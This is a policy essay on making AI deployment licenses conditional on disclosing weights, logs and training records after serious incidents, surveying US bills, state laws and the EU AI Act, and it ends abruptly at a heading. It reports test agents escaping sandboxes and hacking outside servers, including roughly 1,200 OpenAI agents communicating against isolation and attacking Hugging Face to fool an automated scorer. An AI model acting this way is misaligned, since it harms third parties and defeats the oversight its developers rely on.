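# Making AI Deployment Licenses Conditional on Disclosure After Serious Incidents

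## The proposal and the legal background

Conditional deployment licensing is a proposal to let a company release an AI model only if it agrees beforehand to disclose information to government investigators after a serious incident. The company would have to hand over the model, the stored record of what it did, and the documents that show how it was made. A company that refused would lose its permission to operate or face another penalty. The idea comes from drunk-driving law, in which American states treat the choice to drive on a public road as consent to an alcohol test. No US statute in force in December 2026 contains the whole arrangement. Parts of it are already law, parts have been proposed in bills, and the rest is an argument by analogy.

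The case for making licenses conditional on disclosure starts with the fact that, when a model causes harm, the developer has nearly all the material that would explain why, and outsiders see only the results. The government ordinarily gets business records through an administrative subpoena, an agency demand that the recipient can contest in court before complying, and such contests take time. A license condition moves the dispute over disclosure to the licensing stage, when the company wants the government's approval and has no accident to explain.

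### The four parts

Under the proposal, a developer would need a government deployment license before making a model available to others, whether by selling access over the internet or by publishing the model for download. Most versions would apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually define these companies by the computing power they use and sometimes by revenue. Disclosure after a serious incident would be a condition of the license, and a developer that failed to disclose could lose the license.

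The duty to disclose applies only after a serious incident. Without that trigger, the condition would amount to a standing right to inspect, which is a much larger demand and harder to defend. Each law that uses such a trigger defines it in its own way, and some call it a "critical safety incident". A narrow definition lets a developer argue that its accident doesn't qualify, while a loose one requires disclosure after every outage.

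The developer must then disclose three kinds of material. Model weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. An investigator with a copy can run the model and see whether it does the same thing again. Logs are stored records of what a deployed model received, produced and did, with times and versions. Training records document the model's data sources, training methods, test results and changes between versions. These demands are very unequal, since a log covers one stretch of activity, while anyone who copies the weights has the product.

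The final element is the refusal penalty, which applies when a developer declines to disclose and is separate from any penalty for the incident. A developer that was not at fault for the accident could still lose its license for refusing to disclose, much as a sober driver can lose a driver's license for refusing a breath test.

### The argument as five premises

Put as an argument, the proposal needs all of the following to hold.

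1. The government may require a developer to hold a license before it deploys a model.
2. The government may attach this particular condition to the license.
3. A developer that has accepted the condition must disclose, and the government needs no warrant.
4. The penalty for refusing is lawful.
5. The penalty works, in that a developer facing it would rather disclose than pay.

The premises can fail separately, and some can fail in part. A court might accept the condition for logs and reject it for weights. If agreeing to a license condition does not replace a warrant, the government might still reach the same files by subpoena. It might also rely on the rule for closely regulated industries, which allows some inspections of heavily regulated businesses without a warrant. The license would then matter mainly for the penalty. Whether the penalty works depends less on law than on the size of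 the fine and the regulator's willingness to revoke the license. A fine that the developer can pay out of a day's revenue won't get investigators the files, and a regulator may hesitate to revoke a license that thousands of businesses depend on.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer holds a deployment license for a model that it sells to businesses. Its engineers are testing an agent based on that model, a version that can operate software and take actions on its own. They give it a practice network to attack. The agent finds an open route to the internet, breaks into the servers of an unrelated hosting company, and deletes customer records. The regulator asks the developer for the model's weights, the test logs, and the training records. The developer refuses, arguing that the weights are its most valuable secret and a government copy could leak, that the logs contain other people's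 data, and that the training records would be used against it in court.

Incidents like the one in the hypothetical have already happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment to the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. These companies came forward themselves, whereas the company in the hypothetical refuses to disclose.

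The accident also raises a drafting problem, because it happened in a test and the license covers deployment. If the condition applied only to models already on sale, a developer whose unreleased model escaped would not have to disclose anything, and a new company without a license would have none to lose. So the condition would have to bind the license holder for every model it runs, including unreleased ones. That is a broader promise than a driver makes, since a driver must submit to a test only when on the road.

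### The constitutional provisions

Each of the developer's objections has a constitutional argument behind it, though some are much better than others.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Officials generally need a warrant, which a judge issues on evidence that the search will find something. Companies have this protection too, so an inspector cannot enter the developer's data center and copy the logs at will. It is well established that officials need no warrant when someone freely agrees to a search. The license proposal relies on a stretched form of this exception called implied consent, in which the law treats a person as having agreed because of something the person chose to do.

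Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not force a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Corporations and similar bodies do not have this privilege under the collective entity rule, so it does little for the developer, but the engineers who ran the test do have it.

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts have treated trade secrets as property for this purpose, and a secret loses its value once competitors learn it. The takings objection is therefore strongest against disclosing model weights.

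The proposal could raise two free speech issues under the First Amendment. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires a company to get permission first looks like censorship. An order to produce documents can also raise the question of whether the government is compelling the company to speak.

Due process guarantees that the government will not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without fair procedure. A license that a business depends on generally counts as property, so the regulator would normally owe the developer notice and a hearing before revoking it. A related safeguard, pre-compliance review, lets the developer have a neutral decision-maker examine a demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. Due process also requires the law to be clear enough for the developer to know what counts as a serious incident.

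The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury trial for serious criminal charges, and the Seventh guarantees one for many civil suits in federal court. This right matters for premise 4 because it may determine whether an agency can fine the refusing developer itself or has to sue.

All of these provisions limit government. They originally applied only to the federal government, and the Supreme Court has since extended most of them to the states, though not the right to a jury in civil cases. They do not limit private parties. If the hosting company had been a customer with a contract entitling it to the logs after a breach, the developer could not have used the Fourth Amendment to withhold them. The customer would sue for breach of contract, and the court would decide the case on the contract's terms.

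A license condition resembles a contract because both sides agree to it, but the government controls whether the company may do business at all, and the company cannot get its license from a competitor. Courts have responded with the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the rule that government may not always make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. The rule leaves much unsettled about which conditions are allowed, and the second premise depends on that question.

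### Where US licensing stands

The federal government currently has no deployment license for AI models. It has something that many people describe as one.

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He directed agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework around it. Developers who took part could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. This stops officials from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't ban licensing under powers they have from other sources.

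On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and the company shut the models off worldwide because it had no way to limit access to US citizens. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

In between, OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and announced on June 26 that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.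 Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, wrote that officials individually approved about 20 partners. OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, as quoted in Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9, after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had received a green light from government leadership. The White House denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

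Critics doubt the government's claim that this is not licensing. In Roytburg and Nolan's report, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls it an "informal" one without consistent rules. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case, based on the order of events. The government disclaimed licensing, then forced Anthropic's models off the market ten days later, and two weeks after that OpenAI "voluntarily" accepted a limit that it had told staff it did not prefer. HSF Kramer, which advises companies and has less political motive, reached much the same view of the incentives, concluding that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out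 of a voluntary program.

The critics are probably right about the practice, since a company that has watched a rival lose its best models at 90 minutes' notice will feel pressure to comply with a request. But the White House has a point about the law, because no statute required OpenAI to ask or set a penalty for releasing anyway. The Center for American Progress more or less concedes this when it complains that Trump acted without explicit authority from Congress. It wants a statute that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

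CBS News reported that the administration had finalized its framework for the voluntary program in August but had not released it by September 10. The framework was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as still unknown. The threshold for coverage is classified, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets it and decides which models meet it.

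The administration's other instrument is a two-page accord that Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. By Mascellino's account it has four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls are supposed to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which is almost exactly what happens in the hypothetical case. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

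The first deadlines came out of a meeting on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a first board review by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The larger gap for an investigation is that the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives a government investigator the right to see a log.

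### Why the condition needs a license in law

If the hypothetical developer had signed the accord, its refusal would break no promise, because it never promised to give the government its files. If it had joined the voluntary framework, it could leave. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Officials could still subpoena the records or open a criminal investigation, as they could with any company, but they could not revoke the developer's permission to deploy, because it never needed any.

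The design requires a license with legal force, because a company that may lawfully release its model without a license can refuse the conditions and release the model anyway. Bills in Congress would create such a license. A president cannot create one by executive order alone, because an order that imposes duties on private companies needs authority from a statute or the Constitution.

Informal pressure can sometimes get the same files, and a company afraid of export controls might well hand them over. But the company would be giving in to a threat, which is a weak basis for a theory of consent. The driver's supposed consent rests on a published statute that attaches known consequences to a known choice. Nobody can look up equivalent terms in a framework that the government does not publish.

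Export controls come closest to a real license, because they have legal force and the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. But they only govern access by foreigners. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users, and HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A second, similar order might not affect its domestic customers. A license that covers domestic release would require a new federal or state statute.

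## Reports, audits, subpoenas and license conditions

A government without licensing power can still require an AI developer to report accidents, make it open its records to an outside auditor, or subpoena the company. The case for a license condition depends on what the condition would add to those tools.

Reports, audits, subpoenas and license conditions differ in who starts the process, what the government receives, when a judge gets involved and what happens if a developer refuses. The earlier hypothetical, in which a developer's test agent broke into a hosting company and deleted customer records, illustrates these differences.

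Under a reporting duty, the developer decides whether the break-in meets the legal definition, writes its own account and sends it to an agency. A judge sees the matter only if the government later sues over a late, false or missing report, and the usual penalty is a fine.

In an audit, an outside firm decides what to examine. The firm may see the raw logs, but the government usually receives only its conclusions. A developer that refuses the auditor access also risks a fine.

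An agency can issue a subpoena on its own initiative and demand the logs themselves. Under the usual federal arrangement, the developer can refuse and wait, because it faces no consequences beyond legal fees until the agency persuades a judge to enforce the subpoena.

Under a license condition, the agency also chooses which records to demand, but the developer agreed to provide them when it took the license and risks losing the license if it refuses. The statute determines whether a judge reviews the demand before or after the developer loses its license.

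### Reports

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The laws center on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets. A safety framework is a published document in which a company explains how it tests for and limits dangerous abilities.

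California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the statute if they don't.

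New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. It cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds an audit requirement.

The bill in Congress with the most detailed public text is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led it, and it went to committee on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft released days after Trump's June executive order. Roll Call put the draft at 269 pages. The Future of Privacy Forum found in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft's rules on safety frameworks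 closely tracked the state laws. The sponsors then shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill.

There are now two versions of the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Trahan released a summary of an updated one on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill. The clearest change is that the revised bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), does not override stronger state laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the revised bill passed, a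 developer could owe reports to Washington and to several states about the same accident.

Under the July text, the 72 hours start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that strongly suspects an incident therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its inquiry unfinished. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in can sue for the fine and for an injunction.

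The developer's report must contain roughly what California requires, plus "any additional information" that the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official, requires by regulation. Of the reporting clauses in the July text, this one is closest to the proposed license condition, since it applies only after an incident and the government decides what it covers. The Under Secretary could plausibly write a rule requiring companies to attach the relevant logs. Getting model weights this way looks much harder, because a court would probably doubt that Congress meant a clause about the contents of a form to make companies surrender their most valuable asset.

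The July text forbids knowingly false statements in the transparency reports that developers publish when they release a model, but not in incident reports. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency, so this gap matters less than it seems to. Omission is the bigger problem, because a company can write a truthful summary that leaves out the log entry that would have changed the investigator's mind, and the investigator has nothing to compare the summary with.

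### Audits and government evaluators

An auditor can make that comparison. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The July FRONTIER Act would require a large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire an auditor who checks every year whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework and the company's risk controls are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months.

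The auditor and the verifier would both see far more than any agency does today. The auditor gets access to all materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The verifier has similar access to unredacted records, but the developer may impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

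After the hosting company break-in, a verifier could ask for the test logs the same day. It would not need to wait for an incident report or argue about whether the break-in was a critical safety incident, because its access covers ongoing monitoring and the developer's internal use of its models. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million per day. The verifier would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its next report, which goes to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

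But the government would get the report, not the logs. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but even then the bill gives Commerce no general right to see the underlying files. The bill is also inconsistent about the annual audit. One clause has the developer send Commerce a redacted copy of the audit report, while another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send Commerce the unredacted version. A company with something to hide would read the first clause as an exception to the second.

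The only true license in the July text is the one Commerce would issue to verification organizations. Commerce would have to revoke the license of a verifier that departs seriously from its approved plan, loses its independence from the industry, or verifies models whose risks turn out to be poorly controlled. In the last case, the verifier could keep its license by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

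This gives a verifier a strong reason to insist on seeing the records, because it could lose its own business if it accepts a developer's refusal and the model later causes a disaster. So the bill uses the threat of losing a license to get information out of developers, but the threat falls on the firm they hire. The developer's influence over the verifier works against this, since the developer pays the verifier and can presumably look for a more lenient one next time. The July text bars companies from tying an auditor's pay to the results and requires conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, but neither measure stops a company from choosing a verifier for its leniency.

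Anthropic's draft bill is looser. Politico published the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine a lab and its models. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Because evaluators would not need a license, Commerce would have less power over one that accepted poor access.

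The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead of private auditors. They would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on December 2, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. If the hypothetical developer had such evaluators on site, some government employee might already know about the practice network and the open route to the internet. But a statute that lets evaluators test a model before use would still need to expressly grant them the right to take the records of an accident, and the Fourth Amendment applies more directly to a government employee than to a private auditor.

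The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The hosting company could then sue and request the logs in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must produce relevant documents. But the logs would go to that company under a judge's supervision, and might take years to reach a regulator.

### A subpoena without a license

This fall the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from AI companies that it does not license. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that began in the summer, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and disclosed that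 people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

Neither company needed FTC permission to sell its models, so neither had agreed to any conditions in advance. The agency relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. That power is broad, but the FTC would need a consumer protection theory to get the logs of the hosting company break-in. The agency might investigate whether the developer had misled customers about how it contains its agents. Or it might treat reckless testing as an unfair practice, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

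The FTC's usual tool in these cases is a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. A company that objects first petitions the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the agency denies the petition and the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. The judge's review is fairly light. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it defies the judge's order.

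This procedure is fair and tends to favor the agency in the end, but it gives the company time. Each step gives the company's lawyers something to negotiate, and a developer that keeps updating its models can spend months arguing over records of a version it no longer sells. The FTC also cannot suspend a model because its developer refused to answer. It can still put pressure on the developer in other ways, and Anthropic acknowledged that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. Companies often settle FTC investigations by accepting an order with years of reporting duties. Like a license condition, such an order commits a company to continuing disclosure in return for something it wants, but it comes after the problem has occurred.

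### The European Union's powers

The EU has gone further than any American government, but it has not created a license. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, but does not need its approval to release the model.

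After a serious incident, the provider of a systemic-risk model must report relevant information to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice calls for an initial report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, and within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Commission can then use Article 91 of the Act to request the model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention model weights. Its wording seems broad enough to cover them, though a provider would surely argue that the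 Commission can run its tests through an API while the weights stay on the company's computers.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores an information request, supplies misleading information or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, which equals the maximum penalty for about four years of daily violations under the July FRONTIER Act. The Commission sets the fine without first asking a court. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

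These powers over general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. They cover three of the proposal's aims, because the government can demand the material, do so after an incident, and separately penalize refusal. They do not, however, make permission to deploy a model depend on disclosure. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act ties that power to compliance and risk, so a refusal to hand over logs does not automatically take the model off the market. A US agency that copied the European fining procedure would also face American objections about jury trials and prior review, which the Commission does not face.

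### Conditions on deployment

Several American bills would make deployment depend on something, and most of them choose something other than disclosure after an accident.

The July FRONTIER Act comes close in form to a conditional license. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The wording covers unreleased models, so it would apply to cases like the agent that escaped during a test. But the statement contains only the company's name and addresses, its major owners and three contact people. Commerce has no stated power to reject a statement for safety reasons, and nothing in the clause lets it cancel one. The requirement is therefore closer to registration than to a license that can be suspended for bad behavior. Operating without a statement carries a fine of $10,000 a day, a hundredth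 of the maximum daily fine for failing to report an incident.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. It would supply the legal foundation that the informal system lacks. Regulators would still be judging a model's expected behavior on the evidence available before release. To obtain records after an incident, legislators would have to attach a continuing duty to disclose them to the approval and make breach of that duty a ground for revocation. MONITOR would be the natural bill to amend.

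Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other provisions would take 18 months, and they consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

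Other proposals focus on stopping models. A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

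The July FRONTIER Act illustrates why a power to block a dangerous model is a poor way to get information. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could get an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

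These are serious penalties with decent procedural safeguards. But the Secretary has to show the danger, and the developer holds most of the evidence, so a company that withholds its logs makes the danger harder to show. The threshold is also very high, since a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill because the government "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The hosting company's lost records would fall well short of the threshold.

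An emergency order could still produce some evidence indirectly. Each order must list the conditions on which the Secretary will lift it, and one condition might be that the developer supplies the records needed to judge whether the risk has passed. A developer losing sales every day would probably cooperate. This is a smaller version of the proposal's incentive, and it is available only after the government has found that a catastrophe is imminent.

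Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold of deaths, injuries or damage, limited to risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would have to show a court an imminent risk before blocking a model, according to The Next Web. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He has a point if the draft would displace other powers, because the Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic without having to go to court. The same question applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. People who think the June order was arbitrary will see that as an improvement. Neither text would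 require a company to promise to disclose its records in return for permission to operate.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The closest match is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Sens. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, defined by a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide, on request, the material the program needs, such as the system's code, training data, model weights, and detailed information about its training and architecture.

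The bill then prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with those duties. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty.

The bill makes deployment conditional on disclosure, including of model weights and training records, and penalizes refusal itself. Its list of materials omits logs but is only illustrative, so the program could plausibly request them. The bill would ban deployment by statute until the company complies, so an agency would have no license to issue or revoke, but the effect on a developer would be nearly the same as under a licensing system.

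Under the bill, the department could request the weights of a model that had never harmed anyone, and could keep requesting material for as long as the program ran. The proposal's incident trigger is meant to avoid this kind of standing right to inspect. The bill also has no procedure of its own for contesting a request. A developer that considered a request excessive would have to refuse and risk the daily fine, or sue the department first and hope for a quick ruling.

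The bill also asks for more than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly supported. He urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, which is a much lighter burden than handing over model weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* treated his remarks as a sign of growing agreement on testing and transparency, though not as an endorsement of the bill.

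Amending the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to fit the proposal would mostly mean narrowing it. Legislators would limit requests for weights and logs to the model involved and the period after a serious incident, and add a quick hearing before the ban and the fine apply. They would need to expand the FRONTIER Act, which has a trigger, deadlines and a system of fines, but gives investigators no right to the underlying evidence and creates no license that could be revoked.

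Any of these bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Lawmakers have favored putting a regulator in the Commerce Department since at least the previous Congress, when the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed an AI Safety Review Office there. That bill never became law.

None of the instruments has all four parts of the proposal.

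| Instrument | Deployment license | Duty triggered by an incident | Weights, logs or training records | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | No | Report in 15 days | No, a short statement | Up to $1M per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (law, effective 2027) | Registration only | Report in 72 hours | No, a report | Up to $1M, then $3M |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, effective 2027) | No | Incident report | Audits from 2028 | Tied to reports and audits |
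| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Registration only | Report in 72 hours | Records and systems, to private examiners | Up to $1M a day |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Testing and standards before deployment | Incident report | Evaluators test models | Civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | No | None reported | Periodic outside evaluation | None reported |
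| Hawley-Blumenthal (bill) | Ban on deploying without disclosure | No, on request at any time | Weights and training data | Ban, plus at least $1M a day |
| EU AI Act (law) | No | Report without undue delay | Documents and model access, on request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15M |
| FTC demands (existing power) | No | No | Documents and testimony | Contempt, after a court order |

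## Serious incidents and the evidence they leave

Whether investigators ever see a file under the proposal depends on how the law defines a serious incident. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition. In the text of SB 53 that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
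2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The threshold for catastrophic risk is the same as in the July FRONTIER Act, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

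Late amendments to SB 53 limited weight theft and loss of control to cases involving death or bodily injury, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Before those amendments, weight theft alone would have counted as an incident. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers the same four subjects as the state laws.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no numerical threshold, so a single death is enough. The OECD has a similar definition and adds the "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. No state law has a category for near misses, unless a deceptive model counts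 as one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A real case in July 2026 tested these definitions, and it closely resembles the hypothetical one. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which a model tries to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, and it ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without direct internet access.

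ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30 to 40 percent of the targets through the intended flaw, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. By July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

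Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI received an internal alert on July 19, connected it to the intrusion on July 20, and went public on July 21. More details came out at a security conference on August 5. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood released a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

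The early account was partly wrong. In its July post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A "short and plain statement" filed with California the week of the post would have contained the wrong motive. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to.

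### Whether any law required a report

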